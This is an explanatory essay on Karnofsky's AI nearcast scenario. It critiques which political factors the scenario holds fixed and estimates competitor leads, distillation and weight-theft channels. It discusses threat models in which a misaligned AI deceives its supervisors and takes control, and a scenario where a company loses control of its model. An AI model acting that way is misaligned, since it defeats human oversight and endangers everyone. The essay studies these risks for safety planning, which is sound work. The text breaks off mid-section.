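# Political and societal dynamics that AI nearcasts hold fixed

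## What an AI nearcast is and what it holds fixed

An AI nearcast is an answer to strategic questions about transformative AI that assumes such AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating scientific research. The questions include how long a company that can build such a system should wait before using it, what it should share with competitors, and when it should involve a government. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in an August 2022 post and worked through a detailed example there and in later posts.

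Most of these questions concern Karnofsky's worry that a powerful misaligned AI system could deceive the people who supervise it and eventually take control away from them. Companies train AI systems partly by rewarding behavior that human judges approve of, and this can leave a system misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers never intended. An aligned system behaves as its makers intend. Karnofsky does not claim to know how likely an AI takeover is, but within his own example he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance below 10% or above 90%.

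He came to the method because he had trouble deciding what to fund. Advice about AI tends to reverse depending on the view of the future behind it. Someone who mainly fears a careless race wants everyone to slow down, while someone who mainly fears that the wrong country or company will win wants the right one to speed up. It is hard to say which of them is giving good advice when transformative AI might come at some unknown point decades away. A nearcast stipulates one picture of the future, so that one can at least work out the answer for that case.

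### The election analogy and the reasons for the method

The AI nearcast was based on a kind of election prediction. In 2016 the American website FiveThirtyEight, which combined opinion polls into estimates of who would win, ran three models of the presidential race. *If you can't get enough election polling data*, a Digital Trends article from the time, says that one used only polls, another added economic and historical data, and the third was the "now-cast". According to the labels reproduced in 270toWin's *Electoral maps derived from FiveThirtyEight forecasts*, the first two models predicted the result on election day, November 8, while the now-cast estimated "Who would win the election if it were held today".

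A nowcast ignores whatever might happen between now and election day. This makes the problem easier but introduces an error whose source everyone understands. Karnofsky adapted the idea, but he thought that imagining transformative AI existing today went a bit too far, so he used "near" instead of "now". On his blog, Cold Takes, he described the approach more plainly as asking where a ship is pointed before asking where it will end up.

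One reader objected to the name because election nowcasts rest on polls and have a track record, while an AI nearcast has neither. This seems right, and Karnofsky never claimed otherwise. A more important difference is that FiveThirtyEight published its nowcast next to two forecasts, so anyone could see from the gap how much the remaining months might matter. Karnofsky had no forecast to set beside his nearcast, though he said he would later ask how reality might diverge from it.

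Karnofsky gives several reasons for nearcasting, which he calls speculative. First, it gives planners a starting point. Once they know what they would do if transformative AI came into the present world, they can ask which expected changes would alter the answer. Second, it directs attention to early arrival, where he thinks preparation is worth most because the world would be taken by surprise and there would be little time to work things out as events unfolded. Third, planners can repeat it. Someone who makes a nearcast now and another in a few years can compare the recommendations and perhaps learn from how they changed, whereas someone who keeps refining a best guess about a world thirty years off probably learns less. He would not call this even a "good" feedback loop, only one of the few that the subject offers. Each nearcast is therefore tied to a date. "Today" in these posts is the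 late summer of 2022, and whatever Karnofsky held fixed he held at its value then.

His main reservation is that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He ranks the method far below good natural science and expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He goes ahead because the stakes are so large that even a little clarity would be very valuable. He also does not find the evidence against futurism very strong, since past futurists seldom attached probabilities to their predictions. He thinks the skill lies in telling robust themes from details, just as one can reasonably predict that the planet will warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now.

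In a footnote to this discussion, Karnofsky says he trusts predictions about what a technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will adopt or how they will live. This helps explain what he leaves out. Self-driving cars are his example of the harder kind of prediction, because their spread depends on regulators and the surrounding economy. By that standard, political reactions to AI are very hard to predict. When a reader suggested that better institutions, such as improved voting systems, might help society handle AI, he replied that the idea was good, but that the reforms might well come too late and that the long-run effects of any one of them are hard to foresee as its surroundings change. These are fair reasons not to forecast politics, but they don't imply that politics will stay the same.

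### Magma, IAIA and the three phases

The imaginary company in Karnofsky's nearcast, Magma, comes from his colleague Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022), in which it trains a single model into a general-purpose scientist and then loses control of it. Cotra made several simplifying assumptions. Magma races ahead and takes only the obvious precautions, and when it deploys the model, research and economic growth are not much faster than they were in 2022. She made the last assumption to avoid distracting speculation about the effects of an earlier speed-up. She also set aside the question of how people would respond to warning signs, because conversations about AI takeover tend to turn to it before anyone has established what would happen without a response. She thought it more likely that progress would be slower, with many specialized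 models improving over years of use.

Karnofsky kept the company and the training method and gave Magma more caution. His scenario comes to the following:

1. Magma's leadership has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI soon, say within a year, and has not yet done so.
2. The method extends that of 2022. Magma trains large models with human feedback on many kinds of task, and people still cannot tell much about what goes on inside the models.
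3. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety, without having to worry that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe system in the meantime.
4. Little else has changed. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect, but it cannot fully automate research, economic growth has not passed 30% a year (very roughly ten times the present rate), and nobody can use AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

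Magma's 6 to 24 months can come from its lead over other developers, from its rivals' own caution, or from both. If rival *i* is *L* months behind Magma and would hold back a finished system for *d* months, then Magma's room for delay is the smallest value of *L* + *d* among all its rivals. A competitor that is three months behind and would wait nine months leaves Magma a year. If a second competitor is five months behind and would not wait at all, Magma has only five months. Karnofsky mentions both a large advantage and similarly careful competitors, and does not choose between them. The actual length of leads is an empirical question, but he stipulates it. He later added that the story need not fit inside the 6 to 24 months, since Magma keeps trying to stay ahead afterwards.

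During that time Magma faces what he calls action risk and inaction risk. If it deploys a powerful system that turns out to be misaligned, it may cause the catastrophe itself. If it holds back, someone less careful may deploy one.

In September 2022 Karnofsky added a second imaginary body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name is modeled on that of the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit that companies allow to monitor them to an agency backed by a treaty. Karnofsky mostly pictures its power as informal. It has attracted expert staff, and governments commonly follow its recommendations by default. In a more official version, legislatures might authorize the executive in advance to act on those recommendations.

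The decisive period is the months or years in which developers first build and deploy transformative AI. It has three phases, although he expects the boundaries between them to be fuzzy.

In the first phase, nobody yet has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma's top priority is alignment. It also guards its models against theft, seeks deals with other companies (up to and including mergers) to reduce the pressure to race, and shares evidence about how serious the danger is. IAIA monitors the companies and presses the careless ones to behave more like Magma.

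The second phase begins when Magma has such a system and other developers could still deploy a dangerous one. Magma uses its aligned AI for defense, for instance to find and patch security holes or to spot misaligned systems at large, and IAIA raises its standards to match the new techniques. This may not be enough, because dangerous systems may do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times the resources, or because incautious developers may pull ahead. In that case, Karnofsky has IAIA recommend that governments suppress AI development or deployment around the world, using cyberattacks or the credible threat of military force if necessary.

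By the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI has become very low, and the main remaining concern is what people do with AI that obeys them. Several powers might try to dominate the world, or the world might look much as it does now, with a number of strong governments that mostly respect each other's borders.

### What stays fixed

Karnofsky says only that changes other than those he names are fairly minimal. A comparison with scenario planning shows how much this covers. Scenario planners write several futures and ask which strategies work in which of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses the governance researcher Matthijs Maas's term "strategic parameters" for the features of the world that largely determine what kind of strategic problem people face. Scenario planners vary these parameters, while nearcasters keep nearly all of them at their present values.

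Karnofsky never says how many rivals Magma has, and he mentions their caution only as one possible explanation for the months of delay. He assumes Magma can count on those months.

Magma does whatever its leadership decides, without opposition from a board, investors or a faction of employees. Karnofsky also assumes that Magma and IAIA are both "good actors", meaning that they actually do what they can for humanity's long-run future, rather than just intending to, and that each sees the other as a good actor. He admits that this setup is relatively rosy, but defends it as a way to bring out strategies that might be possible. Without this trust, he notes, Magma might avoid relying on IAIA, and IAIA might act as Magma's adversary.

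The posts contain little about investment beyond listing better funding as one possible reason for Magma's advantage. Karnofsky does not consider that investors might withdraw before Magma is done, or that they might invest heavily in its competitors once they see what Magma's leaders see.

In the scenario, institutions work as they did in 2022. AI may already have had a substantial economic effect, but it has not changed how governments make decisions or how the public learns what is true, and any job losses it has caused have had no political consequences. The public appears almost only as customers for Magma's products. The one exception is a parenthetical remark in the post on alignment, where Karnofsky observes that a few high-profile disasters short of the worst case could make companies and regulators highly risk-averse. He does not build this into the scenario. On Cold Takes, he lists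 how seriously people will take the risk as one of the unknowns that lead to estimates of it as far apart as 1% and 99%.

Governments appear as partners, customers and recipients of recommendations. None takes control of Magma, which is still a private actor in the third phase, when it lobbies whichever coalition it has chosen to support. Karnofsky says that by default he keeps mostly the same governments over the same populations, partly to avoid distractions. Other countries appear as a threat to head off, but no war or embargo interrupts the supply of the chips on which Magma trains its models.

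Economists call a factor exogenous if a plan takes it as given and endogenous if the plan lets events and its own actions change it. In Karnofsky's nearcast, the technology is endogenous. Magma's lead is partly endogenous, because the company can protect it through security and lengthen it through deals. Nearly everything described in the last few paragraphs is exogenous.

### Politics as an audience

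Karnofsky's 2022 posts cover more than a lone company solving a technical problem. They include competitors, a monitoring body and governments prepared to use force, and he expressly rejects the view that alignment is a purely technical problem for independent researchers to solve. He also sees a substantial risk that companies racing each other and caring only about sales will build systems that are safe enough to sell but eventually catastrophic, and he concludes that some counterforce to normal market dynamics seems necessary.

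Karnofsky advises these actors but does not model how they would behave. He explains what IAIA ought to do at each phase but says very little about who would found it, fund it or try to stop it. He does warn that anyone who asks a government to suppress dangerous AI must take care that the government does not decide to deploy the most advanced systems before its rivals can, and that excitement over new capabilities could draw incautious newcomers into the field. But both points are cautions attached to a recommendation. He does not ask when governments would react that way, or by how many months the newcomers would shorten Magma's lead.

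His later writing is less optimistic. Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, tells hypothetical stories in which the world tries to avert disaster and fails. In *Success without dignity*, he concedes that his earlier success stories relied on a couple of key actors making many good choices, and he asks how things might go without those choices. He expects standards that companies can game, imperfect security, and incompetent or reckless people inside even the best laboratories, yet he still gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. This relaxes the assumption about how well people behave, but their behavior still doesn't respond to events. He also adds a new fixed assumption, that the groups working on the risk will see essentially no further growth in size or influence. He meant this as a pessimistic test case, not a prediction.

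### Why short timelines are supposed to help

Karnofsky acknowledges that his scenario probably differs from reality in a key respect. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it does today, a very rapid transition, or fast takeoff, lies just ahead. He expects the transition to be much faster than most people imagine, but not quite as fast as the scenario implies. He keeps the scenario partly because a few momentous decisions are easier to think through than a long series of small ones, such as whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system for the twentieth time in a year.

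His other defense concerns timing. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less time the world has to change first, and the more accurate the nearcast's assumptions are. Early arrival also leaves the least time to react, so the assumptions hold best when having a plan matters most. Cotra similarly thought that the sooner transformative AI came, the more likely it was to come about roughly as in her story, and in 2022 she put the chance of its arriving within ten years at more than 5%. The defense requires only that early arrival be probable enough to be worth preparing for.

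This seems sound for slow-moving parts of the world, since few countries rewrite their constitutions within five years. But the same reasoning counts against IAIA, because a short period also leaves little time to build an agency whose recommendations governments follow by default. IAIA is the one large item in the scenario that did not exist in 2022, and Karnofsky thought that work toward such a body should arguably have begun already.

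Reactions to AI itself raise a further difficulty. How strongly investors, voters and ministries react depends on how capable AI has become and how widely people use it, and may depend little on how much time has passed. If AI advances as far in four years as it would otherwise have in twenty, the reactions may come faster but be just as large. Karnofsky could answer that in a fast takeoff most of the progress happens at the very end, inside Magma, where outsiders have no time to respond to it. That answer would work, but the defense would then need a sudden final jump as well as short timelines, and Karnofsky himself doubted that the real transition would be quite so sudden.

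## How to tell whether a fixed assumption distorts a plan

Karnofsky's picture of politics is unrealistic in places, but this does not show that his advice is wrong. The economist Robert Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) that all theory depends on assumptions "which are not quite true", and that a good theorist simplifies in ways that do not affect the results much. He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions are sensitive to it, and asked that crucial assumptions be reasonably realistic. Hansen (2016) quotes a similar definition from the economist Dani Rodrik, who calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantively change the conclusion. Hansen adds that which assumptions are crucial depends on the question.

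A nearcast produces recommendations, so holding a factor fixed distorts it only if letting that factor vary would change which action ranks first. To check this, a planner lists the actions under consideration and estimates what each is worth with the factor at its fixed value. The planner then repeats the estimates with the factor taking other plausible values, weighted by how likely they are, and sees whether the same action still ranks first. For example, a recession that made every action worth a fifth less would not change the ranking, even though it would matter a great deal to the world.

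RAND, an American research institute, used a version of this test in planning for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as important only if its negation would significantly change an organization's operations or plans. In 1990 the Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. It had spent a lot of money preparing for this, but it would operate the same way if it fought alone, so by this definition the assumption was unimportant. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and this assumption was important because the Army would need a different plan if they were not.

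### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI company can spend its spare money and staff on either technical safety work in its own lab (action A) or building state capacity (action B). State capacity means the staff, expertise and legal powers that a government would need to supervise AI. A is worth most if the state stays out, since the company can then use its results as it likes. B is worth most if the state steps in, since competent officials will then be in charge. The numbers below are invented.

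| | State stays out | State steps in |
|---|---|---|
| A: technical work in the lab | 10 | 4 |
| B: building state capacity | 3 | 12 |

If *p* is the chance that the state steps in, A is worth 10 − 6*p* on average and B is worth 3 + 9*p*. A is better when *p* is below 7/15, or about 47%, and B is better when *p* is above that.

A nearcaster who leaves out the state has in effect set *p* to zero, which makes A better by 10 to 3. If *p* is really 40%, A's advantage shrinks from 7 points to 1, but A is still better by 7.6 to 6.6. The advice to choose A was correct even though the nearcaster was badly wrong about politics. If *p* is really 50%, B is better by 7.5 to 7 and the advice was wrong.

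This partly answers Karnofsky's worry that political reactions are too hard to predict. The planner needs only a reason to think that *p* is above or below 47%, not an accurate forecast. Errors near the threshold also do little harm. Someone who chooses A when B is better loses 15*p* − 7 points, which is half a point at 50% and 5 points at 80%. The test is little help in choosing between A and B when plausible estimates run from 20% to 80%, though the planner still learns which number to investigate.

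### Wrong values, missed trends and missed feedbacks

A plan can go wrong about a fixed factor in three ways. The simplest is to assume the wrong value. For instance, Magma's delay might be two months, not the assumed 6 to 24. The remedy is to measure better and update the plan with the new number.

A planner can also miss a trend if a value that was right at the time of writing later changes, as public opinion might. If the chance of intervention is 40% now and rises by five points a year, it passes 47% during the second year, and a company whose work will only produce benefits in year three should already prefer B. Repeating nearcasts every few years, as Karnofsky proposes, would catch a trend like this, though perhaps too late for work that takes years.

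The third error is a missed feedback, where the plan's own actions change the factor the planner held fixed. Suppose the company is also deciding whether to publish a demonstration of how dangerous its models can be, and that publishing would raise the chance of intervention from 40% to 60% and have no other effect.

| | Do not publish (40%) | Publish (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: technical work in the lab | 7.6 | 6.4 |
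| B: building state capacity | 6.6 | 8.4 |

With publication, B scores 8.4 and A scores 6.4. A planner who held politics fixed at 40% would recommend A and see no harm in also publishing, but that combination scores the lowest of the four. The best combination is to publish and build state capacity (B). A planner can find it only by making the two choices together, because publishing lowers A's score by 1.2 points and raises B's by 1.8.

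This case is ordinary. Magma too is supposed to share evidence of the danger in order to change what other people do.

Feedbacks are harder to repair than the other two errors because there may be no single correct number to put into the plan. If the technical work itself produced the alarming demonstration, while building state capacity did not change the chance of intervention, the right comparison would be A at *p* = 60% with B at *p* = 40%. B would win by 6.6 to 6.4, and no single value of *p* gives both figures.

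### The Lucas critique

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) is the classic statement of this error. Economists at the time estimated large statistical models of the economy from past data and used them to compare possible policies. Lucas objected that the equations in these models summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect. A new policy therefore changes the equations used to evaluate it.

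His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Some economists read it as a menu from which a government could choose permanently lower unemployment at the price of permanently higher inflation. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price goes up, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has risen or whether all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. This gives, roughly,

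output = normal output + *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

While average inflation stays at, say, 2%, a statistician will find that each extra point of inflation reliably goes with *k* more output. If the government then permanently raises average inflation to 6%, sellers come to expect 6%, the term in brackets averages zero again, and output returns to normal. The statistician could not have seen this in the old data because the policy had not yet changed. A policy that makes the general price level more volatile also lowers *k*, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

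Leaving out the response can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit would raise business investment, implicitly assuming that firms took any tax change to be permanent. But governments were using these credits temporarily to get firms to invest sooner, and a firm that expects a credit to end has more reason to invest before it does. Lucas calculated that, with a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, a credit that firms expected to lapse almost at once could have about seven times the estimated effect. For a credit that was typically absent for five years and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These ratios assume that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas thought that more realistic delays would probably lower them, but he still expected the true effect to be several times the estimate.

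Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts and thought that his argument mattered only occasionally for forecasting but was fundamental for comparing policies. The analogy between a nearcast and an election nowcast fails here because only the nearcast includes advice, which is meant for companies and governments. That advice could be bad even if the nearcast described the present world perfectly.

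Lucas also rejected the excuse of a short horizon. Some economists hoped that people would adjust slowly enough for the models to stay roughly right over the next few quarters. Lucas replied that some responses are immediate. If a government announces an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people at once spend a larger share of their remaining income. He added that planners should also count the slow responses when they choose a policy, but rarely do. Karnofsky similarly argues that if transformative AI arrives early, the world will have had little time to change. This gives some reason to hold trends fixed, since they take time, but much less reason to ignore feedbacks, because a government could react to an alarming demonstration within weeks.

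The comparison with economics has limits. The people in Lucas's examples optimize, and he thought outsiders could predict their responses only if both groups understood the policy in the same way. He doubted that any model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. Politicians' responses to a novel technology are probably closer to that case than to firms' responses to a familiar tax credit. So the critique is a reason to expect a response, but not a way to estimate its size.

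Lucas's remedy was to compare stable, well-understood policy rules. According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that this remedy is itself open to the Lucas critique, and Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' choices as well. A similar point seems to apply to Magma. If governments respond to their circumstances, so do a company's leaders, and a nearcast in which they simply choose the wisest course omits those responses.

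### Signposts and hedges

The ranking test identifies the assumptions that matter but not what to do about them. RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning to address that problem. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), renamed the important assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change what the plan recommends, and vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. Planners look for assumptions that are both, including ones they did not know they were making. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 implicitly assumed that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market turned soon afterwards.

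For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners then prepare signposts, shaping actions, and hedges. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. A shaping action is meant to make the assumption hold, or fail, if the planners prefer that. A hedge prepares the organization in case the assumption fails. Dewar illustrates them with plans for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio, where a rainy forecast is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedge.

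Dewar and colleagues retell a larger case from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field. The investment made sense if gas prices stayed high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of the region's oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners asked what political change might end the agreement and who might lead it. Their candidates included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985. Without betting on this outcome, Shell had tried harder to cut the platform's cost and had declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves at half of what they had cost six months earlier. One success story is weak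 evidence for a method, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth.

They also offer a rule for deciding when to act. The planner can wait if a signpost will give enough warning for an action to take effect, or if the action would work quickly even after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, the action is one to consider taking now.

In this invented example, if the company knew for certain, before choosing between A and B, whether the state would step in, it would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and average 10.8 points instead of 7.6. A perfect signpost is therefore worth up to 3.2 points, but only if it arrives while B can still be useful. Training officials and passing laws may take years, while a crisis can lead a government to step in within weeks, so building state capacity looks like a hedge that has to start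 before any signpost appears.

Hedges can also cause feedback by making the event they guard against more likely. Dewar and colleagues compare the planner to someone facing a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge, and it may provoke the attack. Similarly, a company that openly prepares for a government takeover might make officials think one is reasonable.

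### The defense of holding things fixed

Every model holds something fixed, and a planner who let everything vary would never finish. A plan with *M* vulnerable assumptions has 2^*M* − 1 combinations in which at least one fails, so ten political factors yield 1,023 scenarios. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise examining the failures one at a time, except for combinations that clearly have special effects. They say 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many, and they cite business experience suggesting that fewer than three alternative worlds show a lack of imagination and more than six are unwieldy.

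To give Karnofsky a reason to change his advice, a critic needs to name a factor, say which way it might move, and identify the action that would then rank first. A general complaint that he neglects politics, or a vague list of everything that might change, is not enough.

This seems right to me as a rule for criticism, but leaving the state out of the story is not a neutral choice, because it amounts to setting *p* at zero. How much that matters depends on what the nearcaster means by the omission. The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, distinguishes claims that a factor has a negligible effect, statements of the domain in which a theory applies, and heuristic assumptions that simplify the theory's development. "A world like today's" could be any of these. If it means that politics has a negligible effect, the ranking test can refute it. If it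 restricts the nearcast to sudden, early transformative AI, the questions are how likely that case is and whether it deserves special attention. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* lists a "reasonably predictable strategic background" among the best reasons for concentrating on such a case, but concludes that those reasons are not compelling. If the assumption is heuristic, as Karnofsky's talk of a starting point suggests, it does no harm as long as somebody later relaxes it.

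Planners can relax a fixed assumption without starting again. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper that grew out of Lucas's criticism, takes existing models of the American economy and lets people's expectations respond to policy within them. Choosing a better political background is different, because that background is still an assumption. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay, describes a road map from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The road map assumes that America has extra foresight and determination, and sets out what its government should do in that case.

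Examining one factor at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose that job losses and a serious AI accident would each raise the chance of intervention by five points from 40%. Either one alone would raise it to 45%, where A is still better, so a planner who tested them separately would dismiss both. Together they would raise it to 50%, where B is better.

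## Competitors, open-weight models and rival states

Magma's delay of 6 to 24 months depends on how many months each rival trails it (*L*) and how many months that rival would wait (*d*). Karnofsky stipulated the total. Researchers have since produced rough estimates of *L*, but they know much less about *d*.

### How long the leads are

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei had a reason to make six weeks sound like a long delay, but outside measurements roughly support his figure for China.

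Most of these measurements concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most of the leading Chinese developers release their best models this way, so the gap between open and closed models is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and America. It estimates the US-China gap at about six and a half months.

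Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had been no better, as measured by an index that combines many standard tests, or benchmarks. This comparison was lenient because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resamples of the data. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

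AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked only at cyberattack skills. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's February model on short tasks and its November 2025 model on longer attacks against simulated networks. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names DeepSeek V4-Pro as the other Chinese model in the comparison. The American government's testing center, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched the February model on cyber tasks, but its overall ability matched only a model from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

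Later figures are somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models. These groups used different tests, so their numbers are weak evidence that the gap has widened.

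These estimates may all be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers cannot see in advance, and *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models in-house for months. For this reason, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds about two months to the estimated American lead.

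Another problem is that these lags describe the past. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to catch up to where the leader is now. A follower that is six months behind by the first measure will need nine months to reach the leader's present position if it moves at two-thirds of the leader's past speed. Someone planning a delay needs the second number, which is a forecast.

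A leading American company's lead over Chinese competitors might fall in the lower half of Karnofsky's range, but its lead over other American companies is probably below the range. If a rival is three months behind, Magma gets its minimum of six months only if that rival also waits three months. The assumption therefore depends much more on rivals' caution than on Magma's advantage.

### How followers catch up

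The American lead over China is short given that American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk says the true recovery is probably larger because followers save effort in other ways too. It calls these savings "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to avoid the wind.

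Followers can copy published methods, or work out unpublished ones once they know a result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less compute. But a follower who learns a method still has to train a model with it, and the leader can keep advancing in the meantime. Epoch also found that two of the smaller Chinese developers were spending much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying had not spared them most of the research.

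Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change employers. Some move from leading companies to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, and others move the other way. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the leaders can probably attract more talent than they lose.

The most disputed channel is distillation, in which a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Epoch says that developers can distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of output, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch weakly guesses that distillation lets a follower match a leader with several times less compute, but doubts that it is enough for a follower with ten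 times less. Small distilled models also lose much of the original's ability. On one mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 72.6%, and a much smaller one scored 28.9%.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude, and in September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it performed nearly as well as the best models and cost 40% less. DW reported that President Trump then threatened to block American access to Chinese models and that his Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, explains their progress.

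The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The claim that distillation happens seems well supported, but the size of its effect in months is much less certain, because the Institute for Progress extrapolated partly from a few experiments with R1.

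Developers can also defend against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious customers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and a customer who uses the model for programming necessarily sees the code it writes and the steps it takes.

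Theft is the most abrupt channel. Anyone who copies the weights file has the finished model, so *L* falls to zero at once. Published lags can't be used to estimate how likely this is. Anthropic takes the risk seriously. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical personal blog Tech Trenches, the prospectus for the company's November share sale mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new model to protect its weights better.

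Finally, followers can buy the chips and training data they lack. Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centers abroad and obtained others through smuggling. They can also wait for suppliers to sell last year's training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk imagines two identical companies, one of which waits a few months, buys the same data for a tenth of the price, and gets the same results with money left over. But followers depend on outside suppliers for these chips and data. Z.ai had postponed releases after losing some of its access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

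### A six-month delay with a three-month lead

Suppose Magma finishes a powerful system and wants six months to check that it is safe before deploying it. Its closest rival will finish a similar system three months after Magma does. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about the rivals.

| Rivals | Room for delay | If Magma waits six months |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, 3 months behind, does not wait | 3 months | The rival deploys 3 months before Magma |
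| One rival, 3 months behind, also waits 6 months | 9 months | Magma deploys 3 months before the rival |
| The same cautious rival, and another that is 5 months behind and does not wait | 5 months | The second rival deploys 1 month before Magma |

If the rival acts independently and does not wait, Magma's caution keeps the world safe for three months and then exposes it to a system that nobody has checked. Magma would do better to cut the delay to three months, do more of the safety work before the system is finished, or persuade the rival to wait. A promise from the rival to wait three months is enough. In the last row, persuading the first rival to wait even longer would not help, because the second rival sets the limit. Magma should focus on whichever rival has the smallest *L* + *d*.

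These figures assume that the rival advances at the same speed whatever Magma does. If the rival instead gets half of its speed from studying Magma's newest models, and Magma releases nothing during the delay, the rival needs six months to do three months' work and finishes just as Magma deploys. The rival slows this much only if no other leading developer releases a comparable model for it to study. With several American companies a few months apart, a follower can usually study another company's models.

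Something like this delay has already happened. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This roughly matches the first row's prediction, though the estimate is Amodei's own.

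### Why more competitors can raise the danger

The number of rivals matters even if all of them would prefer to be careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why, using a small mathematical model of an AI race.

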